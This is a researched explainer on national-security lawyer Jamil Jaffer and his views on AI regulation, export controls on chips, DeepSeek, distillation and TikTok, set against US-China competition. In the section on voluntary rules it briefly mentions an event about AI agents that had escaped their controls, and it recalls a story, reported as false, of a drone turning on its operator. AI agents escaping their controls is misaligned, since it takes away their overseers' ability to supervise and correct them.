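# Jamil Jaffer on AI, national security and technology competition with China

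## Who is Jamil Jaffer, and in what roles does he speak?

Jamil N. Jaffer is an American national-security lawyer who founded and runs the National Security Institute (NSI), a policy and teaching center at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School. He is also a venture partner at Paladin Capital Group, which invests in cybersecurity and other technology companies. He argues that the outcome of the contest between the United States and China depends on technology, especially AI, and that America will stay ahead if its companies can build with little new regulation. He also favors limiting what China can obtain from America.

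That argument uses some terms from law and engineering. Export controls are rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology, such as advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Once a model is published, it is very hard to keep it from a particular country. Preemption is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It matters for AI because US states can pass their own AI laws, and a company that sells nationwide has to follow all of them unless Congress overrides them.

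### From government lawyer to cybersecurity executive

The fullest account of Jaffer's career is *Jamil Jaffer*, an undated profile from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where he is affiliated. The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers in which he holds a committee seat, publishes almost the same text, so the two are effectively one source.

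In the George W. Bush administration, Jaffer was counsel to the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division. He worked on surveillance litigation before the court that oversees foreign-intelligence wiretaps and led the division's part in a presidential cybersecurity initiative. He also gave advice on offensive operations to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and to the military's cyber command at the time. He then moved to the White House as an associate counsel to the president, handling matters from the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

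Jaffer then worked in Congress. He led the House Intelligence Committee's oversight of NSA surveillance under its Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, and was chief counsel on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee under Bob Corker, its senior Republican. He led the drafting of proposed authorizations for military force against Syria in 2013 and against ISIS in 2014 and 2015. According to the biographies, he was also the lead architect of two Russia sanctions laws and the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act.

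Jaffer came to AI from work on surveillance, sanctions and hostile states, which partly explains how he talks about it. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Cyberspace Under Threat in the Era of Rising Authoritarianism and Global Competition* (2024), he groups China with Russia, Iran and North Korea as "global repressors."

From 2015 to 2021 Jaffer worked at IronNet Cybersecurity, a startup, where he was senior vice president for strategy, partnerships and corporate development. Its co-chief executive, the retired general Keith Alexander, had directed the NSA and been the first head of U.S. Cyber Command. Jaffer arranged partnerships with cloud and security companies, looked at possible acquisitions and promoted collective defense, the idea that companies should defend against attackers together. The firm grew from 30 or 40 employees (the two biographies differ) to more than 300 and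 listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

Alexander's influence shows in Jaffer's later work. In August 2020, they wrote an article for *Barron's* on what they called China's economic war on America. Alexander had told Congress that the theft of American companies' intellectual property was "the greatest transfer of wealth in human history." Jaffer repeated the phrase almost word for word in *National Security Challenges* (2024), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, and cited his former boss in a footnote.

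### The claim about the cyber law

Both biographies call Jaffer the lead architect of the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA) and wrongly add that it was "signed into law in 2015."

CISPA was a House bill whose stated purpose was the sharing of cyber threat information between the intelligence community and "cybersecurity entities" (U.S. Congress, *Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act*). The House passed a first version in April 2012, but the Senate did not take it up, according to Ad Law Access's *House Passes H.R. 624* (2013). Rogers and Dutch Ruppersberger, the committee's senior Democrat, reintroduced the bill in February 2013. The House passed it by 288 votes to 127 despite a White House veto threat, but it died in the Senate, according to Inter Press Service's *Cyber Bill Fails in U.S. Senate, but Online Privacy Concerns Live On* (2013). Opponents feared that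 the bill would let internet companies share customers' private information with government agencies and one another without breaking privacy law.

The 2015 law had a different origin. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* lists five bills on the subject in that Congress, including S. 754, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on S. 754, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), calls it "an original bill," which in congressional usage means one that a committee writes itself. The House passed its own bill, H.R. 1560, in April 2015. Congress finally enacted the *Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2015) as one division of a much larger bill, H.R. 2029. The act's first title deals with information sharing and includes sections on protection from liability and on preemption.

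So CISPA was a forerunner that twice passed one chamber. By 2013 Jaffer was already drafting for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. His biography on the National Security Institute (NSI) page for *AI on the Battlefield*, a panel he moderated, is more careful and fits the record: it says he "played a lead role in authoring" CISPA but does not say it was signed into law. The press has overstated his role in a similar way. NSI's list of his media appearances includes an April 2026 CNN headline that calls him the lead architect of the Iran nuclear deal, whereas the biographies credit him with the law on reviewing such a deal.

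### The National Security Institute

The Antonin Scalia Law School (2017) announced the National Security Institute (NSI) on February 14, 2017, and named Jaffer, then an adjunct professor, as its founder. He promised "thoughtful and balanced answers" to polarizing questions on topics such as surveillance and network security. Three weeks later, the National Security Institute (2017) announced an advisory board of nearly two dozen people, including former attorney general Michael Mukasey.

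The experts at the National Security Institute (NSI) are volunteers who have held senior posts in intelligence, defense, technology and law, according to a host in *TikTok Takedown*, the transcript of a panel with Raman, Jaffer and colleagues. They write short papers for policymakers, testify, and meet congressional staff. NSI's *House Roundtable on the National Security Implications of Antitrust Reform* describes one such meeting, a June 2022 lunch where senior House staff heard how antitrust bills aimed at technology companies might affect competition with China. As part of NSI's teaching work, Jaffer, now an assistant professor, directs the law school's master's degree in cyber, intelligence and national security law and teaches classes on AI.

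The National Security Institute (NSI) does much of its AI work through its Cyber and Tech Center. *Powering American Innovation*, a 2025 NSI fundraising brochure, describes two councils that guide the center, one of chief executives, operating officers and technology financiers, and the other of corporate security chiefs. People from OpenAI, Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave have spoken at the center's events. The center says it takes "strong positions on how the United States can maintain its technological edge."

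The public record of NSI's funding is incomplete, but it shows at least $661,000 from the Hewlett Foundation. *George Mason University Foundation* (2017) describes a $25,000 grant to bring technologists into national-security work. The Hewlett Foundation (2018) then gave $150,000 for fellowships and media education, and another $50,000 that year for a strategic plan. Hewlett gave $400,000 over two years in September 2019 and $36,000 for fundraising and staff development in November 2020.

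More recently, George Mason University (2024) announced $1 million from Google's philanthropic arm for a clinic that NSI's Cyber and Tech Center runs with Howard University's business school. Students there give free cybersecurity and AI help to nonprofits and local agencies. The grant runs for seven years, and the first students started in the 2025–26 academic year, according to George Mason University's *From the Classroom to the Community* (2026).

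The National Security Institute (NSI) displays Meta and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association, among the supporters beside its *Donations Policy*. It gives no amounts or dates. NSI's *Give a Donation* explains that all gifts go through a separate Foundation for Scalia Law. Under the policy, NSI refuses any gift that would bring influence over its positions, and it adds that "corporate donations do not fund new research." The founder decides on potentially controversial gifts and is to consult the executive director, a committee of the advisory board and the dean "as appropriate." Jaffer is both founder and executive director, so consulting the executive director provides no independent check.

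Outsiders have little way to test a promise of independence. They can see that technology companies and their trade groups support a center whose founder opposes most new regulation of technology companies, but this could be because donors influenced the center or because they chose one that already agreed with them.

### The investor

A venture capital firm raises money, buys stakes in young companies and profits if those stakes gain value. A venture partner usually works with such a firm part-time, finding and assessing companies or advising the ones it has backed, while the general partners run the fund. Pay varies widely, and Jaffer gives no terms in his biographies or his Senate testimony. He describes Paladin as an investor in early-stage technologies that meet the cyber and "advanced technological needs" of commercial and government customers. His own focus includes dual-use technology,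 which has both civilian and military buyers.

He also has roles at several companies. Stanford CISAC lists him as a director of RangeForce, which trains cybersecurity teams, and of Tozny, a digital-identity startup. He sits on the advisory boards of Constella Intelligence, which gathers information from hidden parts of the internet, and of U.S. Strategic Metals, which produces cobalt, a mineral used in batteries and aerospace. He advises the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies and the expert network Duco, and is managing director of Trigraph Caveat Capital, a private investment firm.

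Several of these interests involve the kinds of companies he asks the government to support. In January 2024 Jaffer urged the Senate Banking Committee to give "significant tax and other economic incentive to startups" and to other firms that can grow fast. He wanted to favor areas including AI, cloud computing for soldiers in the field, cybersecurity, and the production and processing of critical minerals in the United States and allied countries. Paladin invests in startups, RangeForce and Tozny sell security products, and U.S. Strategic Metals mines a critical mineral.

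Jaffer disclosed part of this to the committee. In the first footnote of his testimony, he named Paladin and described its business, but he didn't name any of the companies on whose boards he sits. Eight months later, before the Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, he again named Paladin and added that he serves on "a variety of public and private boards," but identified only a government one. He was not hiding the company names, which are in his public biographies, but a senator who had only the testimony would not have learned about the cobalt. None of these documents shows that his holdings shaped his advice. There is some evidence that they didn't shape his advice on cybersecurity, since he worked on it as a government lawyer years before he joined IronNet or Paladin.

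### Advisory posts and the capacity in which he speaks

Jaffer testified in 2024 in what he called his "personal and individual capacity." He drew a similar distinction at the TikTok symposium in November 2024, when the moderator credited NSI with a court brief supporting the law that required TikTok's Chinese parent to sell it. Jaffer corrected him, saying that a group of national-security experts, many with ties to NSI, had filed the brief, and that the institute had decided it was better not to file as an institution.

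He has held three advisory posts that bear on AI or cyber policy:

- **Cyber Safety Review Board.** The Department of Homeland Security announced his appointment to this board, which reviewed major cyber incidents, in May 2024. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, when the new administration cleared out its advisory committees.
- **Virginia's AI task force.** NSI staff described him in October 2024 as a recent appointee to this governor's panel. His biographies contain no end date, and the one NSI used for *AI on the Battlefield* omits the post.
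- **The AI and national security task force of the Center for a New American Security**, a Washington think tank. Stanford CISAC dates his membership from 2018 to 2023. The biographical note that NSI supplied for the TikTok symposium in October 2024 still had him as a member, which was probably out of date.

He also appears often on television, where AI is a small part of what he discusses. Most of the 2026 appearances that the National Security Institute lists for him are about Iran.

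### Main testimony and papers

His formal statements on China and technology overlap heavily. He acknowledges in footnotes that his January 2024 testimony takes "significant portions" from a paper he wrote for NSI in 2023, and that his September 24, 2024 testimony draws on both. The three texts are better read as one argument, restated and extended, than as separate studies.

- **June 17, 2022:** "Kneecapping U.S. Tech Companies Is a Recipe for Economic Disaster," an article in *Barron's* with Bill Evanina.
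- **July 2023:** *Addressing the National Security Threat of Chinese Technological Innovation*, the NSI paper that the later testimony reuses.
- **January 18, 2024:** testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on outpacing China in emerging technology.
- **May 31, 2024:** *Artificial Instinct*, a report with Jessica L. Jones that compares AI and human decisions in a simulated Taiwan Strait conflict, which appears in the National Security Institute's *Recent Publications*.
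- **September 19, 2024:** testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about the party's use of law to silence critics.
- **September 24, 2024:** testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on cyberspace and authoritarian states.
- **November 1, 2024:** the symposium on TikTok, national security and free speech.
- **July 27, 2026:** "The Cost of Second Place in the AI Race," an interview with *The National Interest*.

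## Why does he think light regulation of AI helps America compete with China?

Jaffer set out his argument in *Addressing the National Security Threat of Chinese Technological Innovation* in July 2023 and took it to the Senate Banking Committee six months later. He regards China as the main threat to American security and thinks that whichever nation dominates fields such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology "will likely also win the larger geopolitical competition." He argues that America leads because its companies spend heavily on research and can try new things quickly under permissive laws. He thinks new rules that burden those companies would weaken the country, so Congress should not impose them unless it can point to "actual, demonstrable bad behavior."

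He supports the point about research with two figures. Private money funds 70% of American research and development, and technology companies make up seven of the ten largest spenders, including the top five. Both figures come from a short paper he wrote for NSI in December 2022, which took one from a Congressional Research Service fact sheet and the other from a 2021 article on Nasdaq's website. They cover all research, not just AI. They show that the country depends on private research, but they don't measure how much of it companies would cut if Congress regulated them.

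In 2023 Jaffer was at least as worried about antitrust as about AI law. He objected to two bills from the 2021–22 Congress, neither of which became law. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest online platforms from favoring their own products, and the Open App Markets Act would have made Apple and Google open their phones to rival app stores. Jaffer thought existing law could already deal with real abuses, because the test is whether a company's conduct harms consumers, not how big the company is. He also thought the bills would lead founders to believe that Washington punishes success and make investors wary of funding growth, while leaving Chinese rivals, with their subsidies and stolen technology, unaffected.

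His other objection was that the bills could harm security by forcing American companies to give foreign competitors deep access to their hardware and software. Congress could in principle write an exception for that specific risk. His point about founders and investors is harder to assess, because he supports it mostly with opinion articles, several of which he co-wrote, and names no investor who held back.

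### What he proposes for AI

Jaffer told the Senate in January 2024 that any AI regulation should rest on "traditional considerations like demonstrable market failures." A market failure happens when ordinary buying and selling gives a bad result, such as when a factory's pollution harms people who never bought its goods. He wanted Washington, before regulating, to encourage the companies, innovators and investors closest to the technology to write their own frameworks and best practices for safe and secure AI.

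As an incentive, Congress could offer safe harbors, which legally protect companies that follow a stated standard. If a developer tested its model as the industry standard requires and the model still caused harm, a safe harbor might spare the developer a lawsuit or a fine. Jaffer suggested this only as a starting point, and he didn't say which laws the protection would cover or who would decide whether a company had complied.

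He cites one precedent, the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide that helps organizations manage the risk of attacks. It only partly fits his proposal because, although companies contributed heavily, a federal agency ran the process and published the result.

Jaffer left room for later regulation, which he wrote in the 2023 paper "would build upon the voluntary frameworks." He opposed starting with broad legislation like the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and bans those in the highest. In 2024 he also criticized President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI for placing heavy burdens on companies. He thought these burdens would probably work like regulation even where they were not formally rules. The order, which President Trump has since revoked, made developers of the most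 powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Jaffer did not say which of its provisions he had in mind.

### Where he wants more government

Jaffer wants the government to spend a good deal more, and he asks Congress to pay for the basic science it has already authorized. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized large sums for research agencies, but Congress has to provide the money separately. By 2023 the agencies were nearly $3 billion short of that year's authorized level, according to a *New York Times* report he cites. He defends this spending against free-market critics by pointing out that basic research is a long way from any product, so the government isn't competing with private firms when it pays for it.

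He wants tax incentives and cheap capital for companies, and block grants that states could spend on teaching science and technology in schools. He admits that schooling takes a long time to produce results. For faster results, he would change the immigration system, which sends many foreign students home to start their businesses after they have studied in the United States. In 2023 he listed several ideas from the Center for Strategic and International Studies as worth considering, including at least 50% more H-1B visas for skilled workers and a new visa for startup founders. Applicants would be strictly vetted for espionage and theft of intellectual property.

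Jaffer's program combines light regulation with industrial policy. He credits America's lead to several things, including public science, venture capital and skilled workers, which makes it harder to say how much of the lead comes from light regulation.

### How he treats the risks of AI

Jaffer gives the dangers of AI very little space. In the 2023 paper he wrote that "some claims" of serious harm were "so overwrought and lacking in substance so as to undermine their own credibility." By January 2024 he had changed "some claims" to "key claims." Both times his example was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also mentioned a story about a military drone that turned on its operator as an example of a claim that later proved false.

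The drone story is a fair example. The extinction statement does lack substance in the sense that it makes no argument, but it was only meant to record who shared the concern. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the kind of companies Jaffer would ask to write the safety frameworks. He doesn't explain why he trusts the people closest to the technology to decide what precautions it needs but dismisses their view of how dangerous it could be.

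There is little sign that he has changed his mind since. CISAC's *Regulate or Innovate* (2025), the notice for a talk he gave at Stanford that April, opens with AI's "transformative opportunities" in automating routine tasks and solving complex problems. In the introduction to his July 2026 interview, the Center for the National Interest's *The Cost of Second Place in the AI Race*, the host asks what the consequences of losing would be and whether Washington can regulate something that moves faster than the law. Neither description reports a change in his views on extinction or regulation.

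His test of market failure may allow more regulation than he suggests. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers losses that neither the developer nor its customer covers, and economists would call that a market failure. His test restrains regulators mainly by requiring that the failure be "demonstrable". That requirement makes sense for harms that build up slowly and that regulators can measure and correct, but regulators couldn't demonstrate the failure behind a rare disaster until the disaster had happened.

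A case from 2026 can support either side. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it said was too destabilizing for cybersecurity to release publicly. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, some members of the Trump administration, which had seemed opposed to restricting leading AI companies, then began to say that some regulation might be prudent. Jaffer could fairly answer that Anthropic saw the danger and held the model back without a law requiring it to. But a rival with a similar model might have chosen differently.

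### Does regulation cost America its lead?

Jaffer's argument depends most on the claim that regulation would make America lose its lead, which is also the claim with the weakest evidence. He relies on a comparison with Europe. In a section heading of his 2023 paper, he called being "behind" Europe on regulation a good thing. In 2024 he told senators that "the very lack of such efforts" had made the United States so innovative by comparison. He pointed to faster economic growth, a larger number of highly successful technology companies, and more private technology that serves national security.

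His sources show that America is ahead on these measures. They include an International Monetary Fund table of income per person, a consulting firm's ranking of innovative companies, and a report chapter from the Global Antitrust Institute, which is part of his own law school. But technology laws aren't the only difference between Europe and America. Europe also has less venture capital, and startups there have to deal with many languages and national legal systems. Isolating the effect of regulation would take a closer comparison, such as one between similar companies just inside and just outside the reach of a new rule, and Jaffer doesn't cite one.

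The timing is also a problem. He wrote in 2023 that America had been ahead of Europe for "the last five decades at least." But the EU adopted the laws he names in 2016 (data protection) and 2022 (digital markets and digital services), so they can't explain a gap that opened in the 1970s. His reply is that America and Europe have long thought differently about regulation. In his account, America writes general rules for fair competition, while European governments try to steer markets toward results they like. That explanation fits the dates, but it is even harder to test.

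Some evidence from Europe supports his view. When American state lawmakers visited, many EU officials spoke in favor of a plan to "radically lighten the regulatory load," according to the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*. The EU has since acted on part of the plan. An amendment in force since July 2026 postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This is decent evidence that heavy rules have drawbacks that even the officials who make them notice. It doesn't show how large those drawbacks are, or that lighter rules would share them.

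China is the more important comparison because it is the rival Jaffer worries about, and it regulates AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argue that China kept innovating while it regulated because it used small rules that officials could write quickly. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* describes the EU as overregulated, as Jaffer does, but describes China as catching up with a mix of strict safety rules and flexible rules on innovation. Jaffer could answer that Chinese companies can bear the burden because the state helps them so much. He put the subsidies at well over a trillion dollars and added the gains from stolen technology. That may be true, but then subsidies and theft would explain China's progress, and we could learn little from it about how a modest safety law would affect an American company.

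Some critics think the fear of losing the race is exaggerated. The Carnegie Endowment researchers point out that American companies have far more capital and computing power than Chinese ones, which gives them an advantage "regardless of what regulations emerge." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that deregulation produces a lasting lead or speeds up innovation.

Jaffer had already addressed capital in his 2023 paper, arguing that investors put money into America partly because its laws let successful companies grow, so bad laws could drive the money away. His own account supports his critics on how long a lead lasts. If China copies American technology on an industrial scale, faster innovation at home also gives China more to copy, and light regulation can't protect the lead by itself.

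Another objection is that oversight helps companies, because people adopt technology they trust. Hoffman (2026) compares AI to aviation in *Accountability and Governance Are the Foundations of Trust in AI*. Planes still fail, but investigators publish what went wrong and the industry learns from it. A small business can't inspect the AI inside its accounting software, so he thinks somebody with authority has to check it.

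Hoffman was endorsing *The Governance Layer* (2026), published by the Paladin Global Institute, the policy arm of the venture firm where Jaffer is a partner. According to the institute, its president, Kemba Walden, said at the launch that effective governance can "ignite innovation" and advance national security. Hoffman discloses that Paladin funds a program he is involved with. These are the views of Jaffer's colleagues, not Jaffer's own, but they show that people who invest in the same industry and worry about the same threats can reach different conclusions about oversight.

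Jaffer might accept much of this. He has asked for incentives to develop AI that is more trustworthy, safe and secure, and he wants companies to follow good practices. The disagreement is about whether companies will do so without a legal requirement, and whether they will tell the public when something goes wrong. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by the institute after an event on AI agents that had escaped their controls, said that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting. A duty to report incidents is much narrower than the EU's AI Act, so Jaffer's evidence from Europe, whatever it shows about broad regulation, has little bearing on such a rule.

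### State AI laws

Jaffer does not mention state AI laws in the 2023 paper or the 2024 testimony, and he does not appear to have published a position since then on whether federal law should preempt them. That question has become central to the debate about light regulation because states have moved faster than Congress to regulate AI.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. As LawAI recounts, supporters renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause," cut it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to federal broadband money. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. The provision would have nullified nearly all state laws aimed specifically at AI without replacing them with federal rules.

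President Trump took up the cause that November, saying the country "MUST have one Federal Standard," and signed an executive order on it a month later. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework asking it to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens." Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* says the document gives few details. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act that would set up a national framework. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will need that kind of bipartisan deal.

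National security can also be a reason for Congress to do more. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, must act decisively because AI is central to security and foreign relations. They share much of Jaffer's concern, but they want Washington to take control of the technology, while he wants it to act cautiously.

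Jaffer's idea of a safe harbor raises the same question. A federal safe harbor that left state law alone would still leave companies open to state lawsuits and penalties. If Congress instead removed state laws without replacing them, companies would face less legal risk and so have less reason to follow a voluntary standard in return for protection.

### Voluntary rules with outside auditors

Washington has begun to try a voluntary system of its own. On September 29, 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum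 standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Jaffer does not appear to have published a view of the Accord. Like his proposal, the Accord relies on commitments that companies accept without a new statute. It also adds deadlines and outside checks, which he left out in 2023 and 2024. His safe harbor would need similar checks, because a court or regulator would have to know whether a company had followed the standard before excusing it.

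Google has suggested a more permanent arrangement. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) proposed an industry-backed organization, independent but under federal oversight, that would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits. This would keep much of what Jaffer wanted from industry while giving the government a continuing role. Under either arrangement, a company that dislikes an auditor's findings may be able to withdraw unless Congress or a contract gives it a reason to stay.

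## What does he want to keep from China?

Jaffer wants to deny the Chinese government American technology, American investment and data about Americans. He has asked Washington to try incentives before bans on technology and investment, but to protect data he backed a law that forced a company to sell its American business.

### The eight routes

In his January 2024 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Jaffer listed eight ways in which China acquires technology from the United States and its allies. One is theft. Beijing may also require foreign companies that want to do business in China to hand over technology, form a joint venture with a Chinese company, or keep sensitive intellectual property in the country. China offers tax breaks to attract factories and research, and Chinese buyers acquire companies that own sensitive technology, sometimes through bankruptcy proceedings. China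 also forms partnerships with universities, companies and individual experts, including through programs that recruit foreign scientists, and influences the international bodies that set technical standards.

Theft gets most of the attention, but in most of the other ways technology reaches China, an American company or researcher agrees to the deal. A company that accepts a Chinese partner has decided that access to the Chinese market is worth what it gives up. Prosecutors can do little about such deals, which helps explain why Jaffer so strongly emphasizes changing what companies find profitable.

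He also wanted tighter limits on strategic Chinese investment in the United States. He complained that the review laws treat a Chinese buyer like a buyer from any other country and that they don't cover some critical technologies and joint ventures.

### American money in Chinese AI

Jaffer told the senators that competing with China means "starving the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] of its economic lifeblood, capital from abroad." He cited figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology showing that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all such deals. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period.

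The $40.2 billion includes what everyone else put into the same deals, and Jaffer acknowledges in a footnote that the American share is unknown. He concedes that it may be fairly small but argues that American money matters because it sends a signal to other investors. This is plausible, since a well-known backer can make a startup look safer, but he gives no evidence of how strong the effect is.

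He would start with voluntary restraint. Investors and companies benefit from America's legal and economic system, so he thinks it reasonable to expect some of them to avoid deals that help an adversary. If too few do, he would add tax and research incentives before using "the regulatory stick." He warns that businesses forced to act against their financial interests will look for ways around the rules. He wants "clear rules of the road" where the government does have to ban an investment or an export, in fields such as semiconductors, cloud computing and AI. He would also deny taxpayers' money to companies that build advanced capabilities in China or transfer technology there.

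Voluntary restraint is unreliable, because the investors in those 401 deals already had every reason for loyalty that Jaffer describes and invested anyway. The US government has since imposed mandatory limits. President Biden ordered restrictions on outbound investment in August 2023, and Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 ban some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and require investors to report others.

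### Chips

Training and running large AI models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Jaffer has made no known public comment on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek or on Washington's decisions about Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. His January 2024 testimony offers only general principles and predates a series of policy reversals.

The Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and three months later told Nvidia it could resume selling the H20, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a weaker chip for the Chinese market. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying it, citing security concerns, according to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*.

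In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates is about six times as powerful as the H20. A January 2026 rule lets officials approve such sales case by case. It could allow exports of up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

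Supporters of strict controls want to preserve America's advantage in computing power. China can hire good engineers and copy published research, but it still struggles to make enough advanced chips, so every chip America withholds should slow it down. Opponents reply that controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues for selling the chips because exports take revenue away from Chinese competitors, pay for American research into next-generation chips and keep Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. ITIF objected only to the 25% fee the administration planned to charge on the sales.

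The H20 episode counts against that argument. After Washington reopened sales, Beijing refused to buy, which gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers what Semafor called breathing room. If China will turn down American chips to protect its own industry, American sellers can't count on keeping it dependent. In a second article, *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, Semafor judged that controls had "undoubtedly helped" American AI, even if they had also sped up a Chinese push for independence that was coming anyway. Which effect matters more depends on how soon China can make good chips in quantity.

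Enforcement is also a problem, because a Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing time from a data center in another country. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at this practice. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries. A week later, Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China to exploit.

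On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee, which heard from Jaffer in 2024, questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about how many advanced chips may have reached China. The number is still unclear, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published the day before the hearing, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and robustly enforcing the controls, and expects something in between.

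The rented data centers support Jaffer's warning that businesses will look for ways around a ban. They don't show that incentives would have worked better, since a government would have to pay a great deal to compensate companies for losing Chinese customers. American policy has fallen short of his demand for clear rules, and companies could not have predicted much of it. In under two years Washington stopped chip sales, restarted them and then allowed a much stronger chip. Its newest rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026).

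### DeepSeek, distillation and the gap in AI models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it said could compete with the best American models at a small fraction of the cost. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, said in The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security* that the constraints on China had "prompted some creative thinking." She also thought many American officials were wrong to think China only stole other people's ideas, because "real innovation" was happening there.

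That April, the House Select Committee on the CCP took a harsher view in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). It alleged that DeepSeek sent users' data to China and appeared to have built its model with stolen American technology and American chips. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can use restricted chips and still find a cheaper way to train a model.

Part of the dispute is about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger AI model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's parameters, and an export ban on chips doesn't prevent the practice. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale."

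Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. The Cipher Brief reported that after R1 came out, Microsoft and OpenAI looked into whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to build its own. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, said DeepSeek may have used distillation.

The size of the American lead is disputed. The House Select Committee on the CCP quoted one unnamed American AI executive, who estimated in April 2025 that it was about three months, not the 18 that some in the industry had claimed. Comparisons of public models can understate the lead because they leave out models that American companies have not released.

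Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on chips and distillation could widen the US lead over China through 2027. Tao, who writes for the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, also quotes Chinese analysts who expect demand for affordable AI to speed up the switch to domestic chips. China could therefore become less dependent on Nvidia even as it falls further behind at the frontier.

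If the lead is only a few months, protecting what American companies have already built matters more. Distillation fits with the eight routes in his testimony, but he testified before distillation became a major dispute.

### The case against TikTok

Jaffer was much more willing to use compulsion against TikTok. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring American app stores to drop TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business within nine months, with a possible three-month extension. ByteDance and TikTok sued, and that August Jaffer and 18 other former officials defended the law in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. They signed as individuals, not for NSI. Jaffer (2024) attached the brief to his House testimony that September, *How the CCP Uses the Law to Silence Critics*.

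Jaffer's argument, which he explained on November 1, 2024, in the symposium debate published by Raman and colleagues, starts with ByteDance's duties to the Chinese state. China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to help its intelligence services, and ByteDance has an internal Communist Party committee. A former executive has said that party members stationed at the company reviewed TikTok's data. Jaffer told the audience that the director of national intelligence had called ByteDance "beholden" to the party, although the brief attributes the word to Christopher Wray, then the FBI director.

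TikTok collected the locations, contacts and messages of about 170 million American users, and Jaffer said it had also switched on microphones without permission. He was most worried about what China could do by combining this information with records it had already stolen. Hackers who breached the Office of Personnel Management, which holds federal employees' records, took more than 20 million files, including background checks on people with access to top secret intelligence. According to the brief, Chinese state hackers also took data on 78 million people from the insurer Anthem, 145 million from the credit bureau Equifax and about 500 million from the hotel chain Marriott.

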